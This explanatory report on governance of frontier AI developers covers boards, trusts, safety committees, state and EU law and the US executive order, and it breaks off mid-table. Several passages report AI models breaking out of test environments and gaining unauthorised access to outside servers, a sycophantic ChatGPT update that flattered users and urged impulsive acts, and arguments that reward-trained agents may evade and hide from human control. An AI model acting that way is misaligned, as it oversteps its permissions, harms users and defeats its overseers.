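In December 2025 Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria in four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them with safeguards, and governing them. The governance criteria cover the matters in the table above, such as who makes the release decision, who challenges it, and whether the board and auditors oversee it.

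The overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice among the twelve on every criterion would score 52%, only about half of what the assessors were looking for. The lack of numerical limits on acceptable risk was among the most common gaps. Without such limits, a board has little to judge an executive's decision against.

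SaferAI based its criteria on risk management in other dangerous industries, and its founder, Campos, took part in the scoring. A company with an unusual but workable structure could therefore lose marks because it isn't organized like a bank or an airline. The scores also measure what companies wrote, not what they did. A developer could score well for having a board committee even if the committee never objects to anything, and could score badly even if its chief executive delays launches, because no written rule requires the delays. The assessment is better evidence of how far outsiders can hold these companies to written commitments than of how carefully the companies behave.

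### The week OpenAI's board removed its chief executive

On November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit removed Sam Altman as CEO. The nonprofit controlled the business, and its directors owed their duty to its mission, not to investors. Four of the six directors made the decision: Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and outside directors Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They announced only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them.

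The board had the legal power to fire Altman, but OpenAI reversed the decision within five days. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and supplied its computing power, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many of them had money at stake, because a planned sale of employees' shares valued the company at about $86 billion. OpenAI then agreed to take Altman back, and Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board.

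The directors never claimed to be blocking a dangerous model, so this doesn't look like a simple case of a safety board losing to commercial interests. The law firm WilmerHale, which later investigated for a new board, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner's emphasis was different in a 2024 interview, which accused Altman of repeatedly giving the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If that is right, the directors lacked the information they needed to properly understand the company's decisions about risk, let alone overrule them.

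The crisis showed that a formal power is worth little when the staff, the main investor and the supplier of computers all oppose its use. The directors made this worse by explaining so little that employees had no reason to support them. They had also used their strongest power, removing the chief executive. A board that delayed one model for six weeks and published its reasons would be asking much less of its employees, and its decision would probably be easier to sustain, though nobody has publicly tested this at OpenAI.

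### What the attorneys general secured

OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation based in California, so the attorneys general of both states had a say when OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, which may pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. In October 2025 both attorneys general reached agreements with OpenAI that allowed the change. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel may have one of the most...*, says the central promise was to put safety and security ahead of financial considerations.

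The agreements made the SSC a key part of the new structure. It had four members at the time, and its chair was Zico Kolter, who heads Carnegie Mellon University's machine learning department. It has the authority to halt a release it considers unsafe. Kolter described this as being able to "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". Its concerns range from biological weapons to chatbots' effect on mental health, so it covers much more than the Preparedness Framework does.

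Kolter sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the business's board. Under the agreement with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, Kolter may attend all the business's board meetings and see the information it receives about safety decisions. This should help with the problem Toner described. The outside evaluator Transluce can also take its concerns directly to the SSC, which gives the committee a source of information that management doesn't control.

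Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. The agreements still matter because OpenAI's board created the committee and could have weakened it at any time, whereas a change now could bring OpenAI into conflict with two state governments. The committee used to resemble the EPA's IRIS programme, which its own agency could dismantle. It is now somewhat closer to the nuclear regulator, whose separation only Congress could reverse.

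The other three members, including the retired general Paul Nakasone, also sat on OpenAI's board. Altman had left the committee in 2024. Directors who share responsibility for a business know more about it, but they will also find it harder to stop a launch that its finances depend on. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the AI policy group Encode and a frequent critic of OpenAI, thought the commitments might be very important or might "just be the words on paper". He was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire its own staff. Without staff, four part-time directors would have to rely on summaries from the company they oversee.

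### A director who expects things to go wrong

In September 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, joined the nonprofit's board and the SSC. He had been one of the first five trustees of Anthropic's LTBT, so he has served on the main oversight body at each company.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% over the next three years. Together these figures imply a higher risk in the second and third years than in the first, at about 6% each. Christiano described the figures as subjective beliefs, not the output of a model, and did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

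The estimate rests on two arguments. First, AI may soon be able to do all of AI research, and each improvement would then produce more and better researchers. Christiano thinks this could lead to more algorithmic progress in six months than in the nearly ten years before. Second, developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to undermine human control and hide what they are doing. Either problem would make the other harder to fix.

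Few companies appoint a director who publicly holds such views. Christiano can question technical arguments himself, which is valuable on a small committee. The extent of the committee's powers is less clear. Kolter spoke of delaying releases, but much of the danger Christiano describes would come from models that OpenAI uses internally to build their successors. The board can also reverse decisions about internal use, if it hears of them in time. It has no power over other companies, and Christiano believes that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would take coordination within and between countries.

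OpenAI's frameworks set no limit on the probability of a catastrophe, so if the SSC agreed that the risk was 4% a year, it would have to decide for itself whether that was too high.

### The trust that elects Anthropic's board

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh its mission against stockholders' financial interests. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that this legal status alone lets directors put safety first but gives nobody outside the company a say in choosing them. Anthropic therefore created a special class of stock, Class T, that lets the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elect and remove directors. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the share of the board they elect was to grow as time passed and the company raised more money.

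The trustees do not ordinarily approve releases. Their main power is to choose the people who could overrule the CEO, which takes time and works only if those people are willing to do it. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so the company's executives can't refuse to reappoint a critical trustee the way OpenAI's executives could with a member of its SAG.

For a while the trust made little use of this power. At one point it was down to three trustees and had appointed one director when it could have appointed three. By October 2026 it had the right to fill four of the board's seven seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, lists the trust's directors as Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, with the fourth seat vacant. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, held two of the other seats, and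 a representative of investors held the third.

The vacancy left the trust's directors without a majority. They could outvote the others 4 to 3 when all four of their seats were filled, but with one empty, each side had three votes, and Anthropic's charter let the CEO break a tie. The trustees could restore their majority by filling the seat, but until they did, the body meant to supervise the CEO could not outvote him.

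The directors elected by the trust may not vote together anyway. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told Time magazine in 2024 that even these directors have duties to the company's stockholders. Time concluded that they probably couldn't do anything as drastic as OpenAI's board had done. That conclusion seems too strong, since directors of a public benefit corporation can put its mission ahead of profit if they weigh the competing interests properly. But a director who expects to be sued will want much better evidence of AI risk before acting, and such evidence is rare.

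The trustees' expertise is mostly in fields other than AI safety. After two appointments in 2026, they were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. A fifth seat was empty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers the LTBT a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That may be fine for choosing directors, but it is a bigger handicap when the trustees have to decide whether a risk report needs an outside review, or whether to approve a report that relies on what competitors are doing.

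### Who can change the trust

Anthropic never made the trust permanent. In 2023 it described "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. One argument for this is that trustees who choose their own successors could become incompetent or eccentric, and otherwise nobody else could remove them. But the provisions also let the people the trust is supposed to restrain get rid of it, if enough of them agree. Fortune (2026) cites a paper that rates Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's, while noting that a supermajority of investors can end the trust.

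Outsiders have had trouble judging how easily stockholders could override the trust. loops found nothing in Anthropic's charter that let stockholders do this, and a separate rule for converting the trust's special share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent. The override mechanism therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public in early October 2026.

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed on October 26 before selling shares to the public, revealed a new balance of power. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the classes of stock.

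| Class | Who holds it | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and others | Together, at most 49.9% of the vote |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on almost everything, including every director the trust doesn't elect |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | No vote unless the law requires one |
| T (one share) | The LTBT | Election of a majority of the board |

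The trust's share has no expiry date, but the founders' share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in their company for 90 days. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to use their share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes.

According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees can together overrule the LTBT. A rough calculation shows how close the founders come to being able to do so alone. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, or about 1.7 billion between them. Anthropic put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into a charitable fund, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares. The founders' Class A shares are therefore about a tenth of the company and carry at least 5% of the vote, which brings the founders' total to about 55%. If ending the trust took two-thirds of all votes, counted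 in the same way, the founders would need another 11 or 12 percentage points. That is about a quarter of the votes everyone else holds, and employees could supply them if they owned enough shares.

The founders would find this difficult to do quietly at a listed company, and they have given no sign of wanting to. They designed the trust, and each has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares. But the trust is weakest against the founders, who include the CEO and at least one person who has served as RSO. It protects better against outside investors, who might otherwise demand faster releases and now have almost no votes that matter.

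### What a stock market listing changes

Anthropic's structure largely prevents a listing from handing the company to shareholders who care only about profit, which people often worry about when an AI company goes public. Holders of its public shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote, according to the filing. Before the listing, some investors elected a director of their own. Now the founders use their share to decide every seat that the trust doesn't fill. Structures like this are common; 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock.

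Directors of a listed company would have to consider the share price before delaying a model, even if no shareholder could vote them out. Employees can see the value of their shares change every day, and a falling price makes it harder to hire researchers and pay for computers. Mowshowitz noticed the influence of investors in the language of the filing itself. In his reading, Anthropic played down both the danger of AI and its willingness to pay for safety, and told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not get AI to improve itself. It also said that any slowdown had to be industry-wide. A board that has sold shares on that basis will find it harder, though not impossible, to stop research on self-improvement.

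A listing also forces companies to disclose information that private companies can keep to themselves. The filing made the share structure public, and Anthropic announced in a later filing that it had met its threshold for automated research.

The main question at OpenAI is whether the October 2025 agreements will survive its expected stock market listing. A legal scholar told Fortune that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify the agreements if investors disliked the structure enough to lower the share price, and that Altman "seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants". The attorneys general could refuse, but they agreed to the last restructuring partly because OpenAI argued that it needed the money, and it could make that argument again.

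### Does an unused veto show weakness?

In the same 2025 interview, O'Brien asked Kolter whether the SSC had ever halted a release or required changes to one. Kolter declined to answer because the committee's proceedings are confidential. Critics of company oversight tend to take this kind of silence as a bad sign. OpenAI has released many models since it created the committee, and these critics argue that people would probably have heard if the committee had stopped an important one.

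The usual reply is that a veto mostly affects decisions before anyone votes. Executives who know that a committee will reject a model with weak safeguards will strengthen them first or won't submit the model. The committee could therefore influence every launch without formally refusing one. Courts, banking supervisors and parliaments all influence people this way, so it would be wrong to dismiss the reply as an excuse.

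How much an observer can learn from an unused veto depends on how often a strong committee would have used it. Suppose the observer initially thinks a committee is equally likely to be strong or useless, then sees it refuse none of ten launches. A useless committee would always produce that result. If executives prepare so well that a strong committee would refuse only 1 launch in 20, it would refuse none of the ten about 60% of the time, and the chance that the committee is strong falls from 50% to about 37%. If launches are so rushed that a strong committee would refuse 1 in 4, it would refuse none of the ten only about 6% of the time, and that chance falls from 50% to about 5%.

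The reply therefore holds only if executives change their plans in advance, and they have little reason to unless they believe the committee would act. The events of 2023 may have weakened that belief at OpenAI, because everyone there saw what happened to directors who used their strongest power. The agreements with the attorneys general may have restored some of it. David Robinson's account of constant haste at OpenAI fits the rushed case better than the careful one, although it is only one former employee's view.

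In practice outsiders can't do this calculation, because they don't know whether the SSC has refused anything. They also don't know how often it has asked for changes, which would be the best evidence that it works before a formal vote. The committee could publish these numbers once a year without revealing any secrets. If it reported, for example, that it had reviewed 14 launches, asked for stronger safeguards in 5 and delayed 2, outsiders could tell that it wasn't idle. Anthropic's board and trust could do the same for risk reports. When Christiano joined the SSC, he wrote that the world should judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but outsiders can't yet verify the committee's own record.

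## What does the law say about who holds these roles?

Boards, trusts and advisory groups at AI companies get most of their powers from documents the companies wrote. California, New York and the European Union have now put some duties into law. The US federal government intervened in 2026 without passing a law. The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Regime | In force | Who defines the risk | Who measures it | Who accepts it | On breach |
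|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 1, 2026 | The state defines catastrophic harm; the developer sets thresholds | The developer | The developer | The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | Much as in California, but a state office can make rules | The developer | The developer | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
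| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | The EU names four risks; the developer sets the criteria | The developer, usually with outside evaluators | The developer, though the European Commission can reverse it | Fines of up to 3% of turnover, or withdrawal of the model |
| US executive order | Since June 2026, voluntary | The head of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers | The developer, with government access | Formally the developer | No penalty for declining |

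### California makes companies keep their own rules

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies from January 1, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The text of the law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), requires these companies to publish a safety framework and comply with it.

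The state decides which harms count. They include a single incident in which a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people by giving expert help with a weapon, committing a serious crime without human supervision, or evading control. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", but the law doesn't specify a probability or a capability threshold. The company chooses its own thresholds, tests its models against them and decides whether to release them.

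In the earlier invented example, a model scored 53 on a hacking test. Under SB 53, a company with a threshold of 50 would break the law if it released that model without the safeguards its framework requires, while a company with a threshold of 60 could release it legally. Because the law penalises a company for breaking its published rule but not for having a weak one, it gives a cautious company a reason to promise less. The law also doesn't stop a chief executive from overruling the safety staff if the company's framework allows that, as OpenAI's does.

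A company can still change the rule when it becomes inconvenient. It must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days, so it could loosen a threshold on May 1, release a model on May 2 and explain the change at the end of the month. This is better than a silent rewrite, because the company must give a reason that outsiders can examine.

The law requires less for measuring risk. By the time it releases a model, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, but it doesn't have to use them. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Amendments to the bill made these summaries confidential and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1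 million, according to a California Legislature analysis.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but the definition is narrow. If an AI agent broke into another company's servers and caused modest damage but no injuries, the developer would have to report it only if the model had also deceived the developer to get around controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

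### Legal protection for the people who measure

SB 53 also lets employees enforce in court some of what companies promise in their whistleblowing policies. It protects employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger, or a violation of the Act, to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or a colleague in a similar safety role who has the power to investigate. They need only reasonable cause to believe that the danger or violation exists.

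If an employee sues and shows that the report probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed the person anyway. If the company loses, the court can make it pay the employee's legal fees. Large developers must run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports every quarter with directors and officers, except those whom a report accuses.

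SB 53's list of people who may receive a protected report doesn't include outside evaluators or journalists. The law would therefore probably not have protected Korbak's conversations with METR, which OpenAI reportedly gave as the reason for his dismissal. An earlier version of the bill covered contractors, but the legislature removed them before it passed. Employees outside the safety teams have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

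The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code on AI safety warned that existing whistleblower protection had gaps and asked for a dedicated reporting channel. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, has since launched a whistleblower tool, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

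### New York adds a standing office

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, was not yet in force in early December 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments on March 27, 2026, that brought it closer to California's law. The law firm Davis Polk explains that large developers will have to publish and follow a framework, and that all frontier developers will have to report critical safety incidents to the state's Department of Financial Services. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026).

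The main difference from California is that a new office within that department will oversee the law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the office can make rules, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls this authority broad. With staff and rule-making power, the office could, over time, take over some of the work of defining risk, but it is still unclear whether it will have the expertise or legal authority to set a standard such as a capability threshold.

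### What the EU's code requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Its code of practice describes one way to comply. The European Commission calls the code voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign still has to obey the Act. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories.

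The code's safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, names four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each one, the developer defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. The developer must explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and add a safety margin for weak testing, later improvements and safeguards that fail.

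The developer may go ahead with developing, using or selling a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, the developer must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it, and then assess it again.

Developers still write the criteria and make the decision, but they have to defend both to a regulator. The AI Office receives the unredacted framework and, by the time a model goes on sale, should normally also have a report that justifies accepting the risk, identifies what would undermine that justification, and describes how the company made the decision. An honest description would be hard to write without mentioning any safety advisers the company had overruled.

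**Separating the roles.** The code's section on responsibility goes further than either state law in dividing the work inside a company, along lines similar to those in banking. A signatory can satisfy it by doing four things:

- A board committee or another suitable independent body oversees how the company manages risk.
- Executives who run activities such as research or product development own the risks those activities create.
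- At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors the process and conducts risk assessments. This person must not also run research or product development.
- An internal auditor or equivalent reports to the board on whether the process is adequate.

A company may choose a different arrangement if it can show that it has clearly assigned the responsibilities. The third point could be a problem for OpenAI if The Next Web was right that the company moved safety back into research in July. A company can follow all four points and still have its head of research and chief risk officer report to the same chief executive, who then settles their disagreements. The code also requires boards to check whether the people responsible for risk have enough staff, money and computing power.

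**Outside evaluation.** Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test a model unless it is about as safe as one that has already passed, or they can't find anyone suitable. To use the second exception, a developer must have searched early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Evaluators still depend on the developer to appoint them.

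The code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations, inside or outside the company. The hypothetical launch schedule described earlier, with three weeks between the end of training and release, would fall short, as would the week or less that some testers reportedly had with OpenAI's o3. After release, a developer must give some outside evaluators free access to the model, and it normally can't delay their findings for more than 30 business days.

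### How the EU enforces its rules

The Commission's enforcement powers, which took effect on August 2, 2026, let it demand information and access to a model, require safeguards, and restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million, several hundred times California's maximum for one violation. The power to withdraw a model, which SB 53 gives to nobody, matters more for risk acceptance than the fines do, because it lets a public authority reverse the developer's decision.

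The European Commission calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice", with formal powers to follow where discussions are not enough. Mätzler dates the first formal requests for information to August 24, but Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, dates them to September 1 and counts more than 30 recipients.

The first hard case concerns AI agents that broke out of testing. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the AI Office found the documents volunteered by the two companies insufficient and sent them formal questions about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubts about whether the Act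 covers models that escape from a test environment. If it doesn't, the code's rule against continuing to develop a model with unacceptable risks may be hard to enforce before the model goes on sale, and some of the worst damage could happen by then.

### How OpenAI answers the rules

OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework to respond to both California's and the EU's laws. In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of the new framework, so the laws have led OpenAI to describe and extend its existing process more than replace it.

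OpenAI makes one of its companies, OpenAI OpCo LLC, responsible for complying with California's law. Another, OpenAI Ireland Limited, provides OpenAI's models in the EU and is responsible for complying with the code. Its board oversees systemic risk "for EU purposes".

This gives the EU a board to hold responsible. But a subsidiary's directors don't normally supervise the parent company's chief executive, who makes the release decision at OpenAI. The Irish company might be able to refuse to offer a model in Europe, since it is the legal provider there, but the framework doesn't describe such a power. The section also doesn't name an internal auditor, or an executive who assesses risk without running research or products. The published document is a summary, so the version that OpenAI gives the AI Office may fill these gaps.

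OpenAI also says only that it "may" seek input from outside experts, while the code requires independent evaluators unless an exception applies.

OpenAI is more specific about its safety margin. It treats the result of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, and has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out. Under that approach, the invented model's first score of 46, with its error margin, would have counted as over the threshold of 50.

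### A federal veto without a licensing law

President Trump signed an executive order on June 2, 2026, that asked AI companies to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. He had withdrawn a draft in May, hours before he was due to sign it, over concerns that it could slow American companies in their race with China, according to Just Security. Compliance with the order was voluntary. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes its clause that nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting".

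On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using one of them, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic restored the models on July 1. On June 26, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to this under pressure and did not want such a process to become "the long-term default".

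Critics with very different politics concluded that the government had created a licensing system in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it an involuntary system of prior approval, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary "in name only". However, the order disclaims creating such a system, and no law provides for a licence. An analysis in Just Security argues that the courts would quickly block a mandatory permit scheme unless Congress authorised it.

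Both descriptions are partly right. A company doesn't need a licence to release a model, but since June it has had good reason to think that the government might stop a release it dislikes. Under a licensing law, companies would at least know what they had to prove and be able to appeal. The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in August without publishing it. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and who had access to it.

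The government helps to define risk, because the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models count as "covered". It can also help measure risk by examining models before release. Formally, it leaves the decision to accept risk to the companies. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, its president, Greg Brockman, said as reassurance that the government had not asked for any changes. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) pointed out that the government had no approval to give, so only OpenAI had cleared the model.

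In June, however, the government took over the power to refuse a risk. It could stop a model without taking responsibility for the ones it let through. It also decided what was too dangerous, judged the evidence and enforced the decision itself, without a published threshold. This has the same weakness as a company in which one executive holds all three roles. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* raised the suspicion that the real motive was a feud with Anthropic over military uses of its models. This is only a suspicion, but published criteria would have made it much easier to test.

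### Who should accept risk for the public?

All these regimes make each developer judge its own models, while the public bears the combined risk from all of them. Suppose five developers each accept a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe. If the chances are independent, the public faces about a 4.9% yearly chance of at least one catastrophe (1 − 0.99^5). To keep the total at 1%, each developer could accept only about 0.2%. No developer can work out its share alone, because it depends on how many others there are and how much risk they take.

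Comparing each model's risk with that of its rivals can completely hide the total risk. Suppose all five developers offer models that would help an attacker equally well. Each can truthfully report that withdrawing its own model would change almost nothing, because the attacker would use another. Regulators would then receive five reports of negligible added risk, even though the models together pose a serious danger. SB 53 partly prevents this, because its exclusion for risks from publicly available information doesn't apply when the only other source is another AI model.

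**Developers.** AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* argues that practitioners should shape standards through experience, because the resulting rules adapt faster and are less likely to protect established companies from new ones. This is a good argument for letting developers design tests and safeguards, but it doesn't explain who would limit the combined risk, or why people who profit from a release should decide how much danger everyone else faces.

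Several US proposals would give a regulator a role. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested vetting AI models before release "just like an FDA drug". Transformer notes that Anthropic has also argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. Mills reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill in September 2026 to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A regulator that saw every developer's risk estimates could add them up, which no developer can do.

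The regulator would need people who understand those estimates. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and warned that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier. They also pointed to the UK's AISI, which had recruited leading specialists by paying more and hiring faster than usual. The shortage of expertise therefore seems fixable if governments are willing to pay.

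Governments' own interests are harder to deal with. The James Madison Institute warns that an administration that vets models before release could extract political concessions from the companies, including over their models' output. Governments also want powerful AI for their armed forces and economies, so a regulator could as easily be too lenient as too strict. Fixed terms for the regulator's leaders, published reasons for its decisions and a right of appeal would help with both problems, though the history of nuclear regulation suggests that politicians would keep pressuring the regulator.

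Under **licensed private verification**, a government sets the required level of safety and licenses private organisations to check whether developers meet it. These verifiers could pay salaries that attract experts and update their tests faster than a legislature can change a law. But if developers choose and pay the verifiers, the verifiers may compete by being lenient, and they would face the same pressure as Boeing's engineers did. A public body would have to assign the verifiers, or at least revoke the licences of those that missed obvious dangers, and it would need enough expertise of its own to notice what they missed.

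If tolerable risk depends on society's values, elected legislators have the best claim to set it. They can't review every model, but they could set the overall limit and leave a regulator to apply it. California's legislators defined a catastrophe but set no limit on how likely one may be. The yearly review they ordered covers which models and companies the law should apply to, not how much risk it should allow.

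A legislature could limit the total risk, a regulator could divide that limit among developers and stop any that exceeded their share, and licensed verifiers could check the estimates. Nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably, so the regulator would have to depend heavily on judgement and would need to publish enough of its reasoning for others to challenge it.

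## When have decision-makers overridden those who assess the risk?

California's law lets an AI company's executives overrule their safety staff if the company's own framework allows it. Before that law took effect, executives at several companies had reportedly gone ahead with products without the support of the people assigned to assess them. Some executives rejected the assessors' advice, while others skipped a review or limited it so much that it could reveal little.

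The evidence for these cases varies in strength. A company's own admission is the strongest evidence, because companies rarely invent failures. Internal documents are nearly as good, though a journalist may see only some of them. Named witnesses risk their reputations, and those who testify under oath can be prosecuted for lying, but they may hold grudges. Anonymous sources are the weakest, because readers can't tell how much those sources saw or what their motives are.

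| Case | What the assessors said | Who went ahead | Commercial pressure | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's test in India, 2022 | They had not approved it | Microsoft | Unclear | Insiders' accounts, reported in a book |
| Google's Bard, 2023 | It wasn't ready | Senior Google leaders | A "code red" over competition | Anonymous staff, with a reply from a named manager |
| OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | Unclear | Sam Altman reportedly tried to avoid the review | Unclear | Sworn testimony |
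| OpenAI's GPT-4o, 2024 | They had too little time | OpenAI's leaders | A fixed launch date | Anonymous staff, with a partial admission |
| ChatGPT update, 2025 | It felt "slightly off" | OpenAI, which names nobody | Users in a trial liked it | The company's admission |
| OpenAI's monitoring of tests, 2026 | Employees called it inadequate | OpenAI executives | Release dates | Emails, with an admission about later warnings |

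### Google's review of Bard

Google released its chatbot Bard in March 2023, less than four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to a Bloomberg report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, Google's leaders had declared a competitive "code red" in December and become more willing to take risks. Employees said the leaders thought the public might forgive a flawed product if Google called it an "experiment".

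That same December, Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google, called a meeting of the Responsible Innovation group, which was in charge of upholding the company's AI principles. Google scored its products' readiness for release in several categories. Gennai told the group that engineers still had to reach 100% on child safety, but that Google might not have time to wait for perfection in other areas. So the assessors knew three months before they reviewed Bard that their manager expected compromises.

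In March two of Gennai's reviewers recommended blocking Bard's release because they were concerned that it made false or dangerous statements and thought it wasn't ready despite its safeguards. Two people familiar with the process told The New York Times that Gennai then altered the document to remove the recommendation and play down the risks. Business Insider India reports that Gennai said she had added to the list of potential risks. She also said that the decision wasn't hers alone and that senior leaders from other groups had made it, according to InsideHook's *Google Employees Called AI Chatbot Bard a “Pathological Liar”*.

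Both accounts could be true, because a manager can add risks to a list and still delete the recommendation at the end. The important question is whether the senior leaders knew that two reviewers wanted to stop the launch. If they did, they rejected advice they were entitled to reject. If the recommendation had been deleted before the document reached them, they were in much the same position as the NASA officials who launched Challenger without knowing that engineers had objected. Google could have avoided the dispute by sending the leaders the reviewers' original text with Gennai's comments attached.

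According to 9to5Google, Bloomberg also reported that Google had told its AI ethics staff not to obstruct or try to kill its generative AI tools. A Google spokesperson replied that the company was still investing in the teams that apply its AI principles.

### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

The best-documented case is one that OpenAI described itself. On April 24 and 25, 2025, the company rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning overly flattering and agreeable. It also confirmed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledged that such behaviour could affect users' mental health and make them emotionally dependent on the chatbot. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy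 in GPT‑4o*.

The problem started in training. OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them using several "reward signals", and adjusts the model to give more answers like those that score well. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change looked like an improvement by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

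OpenAI then ran its usual checks.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
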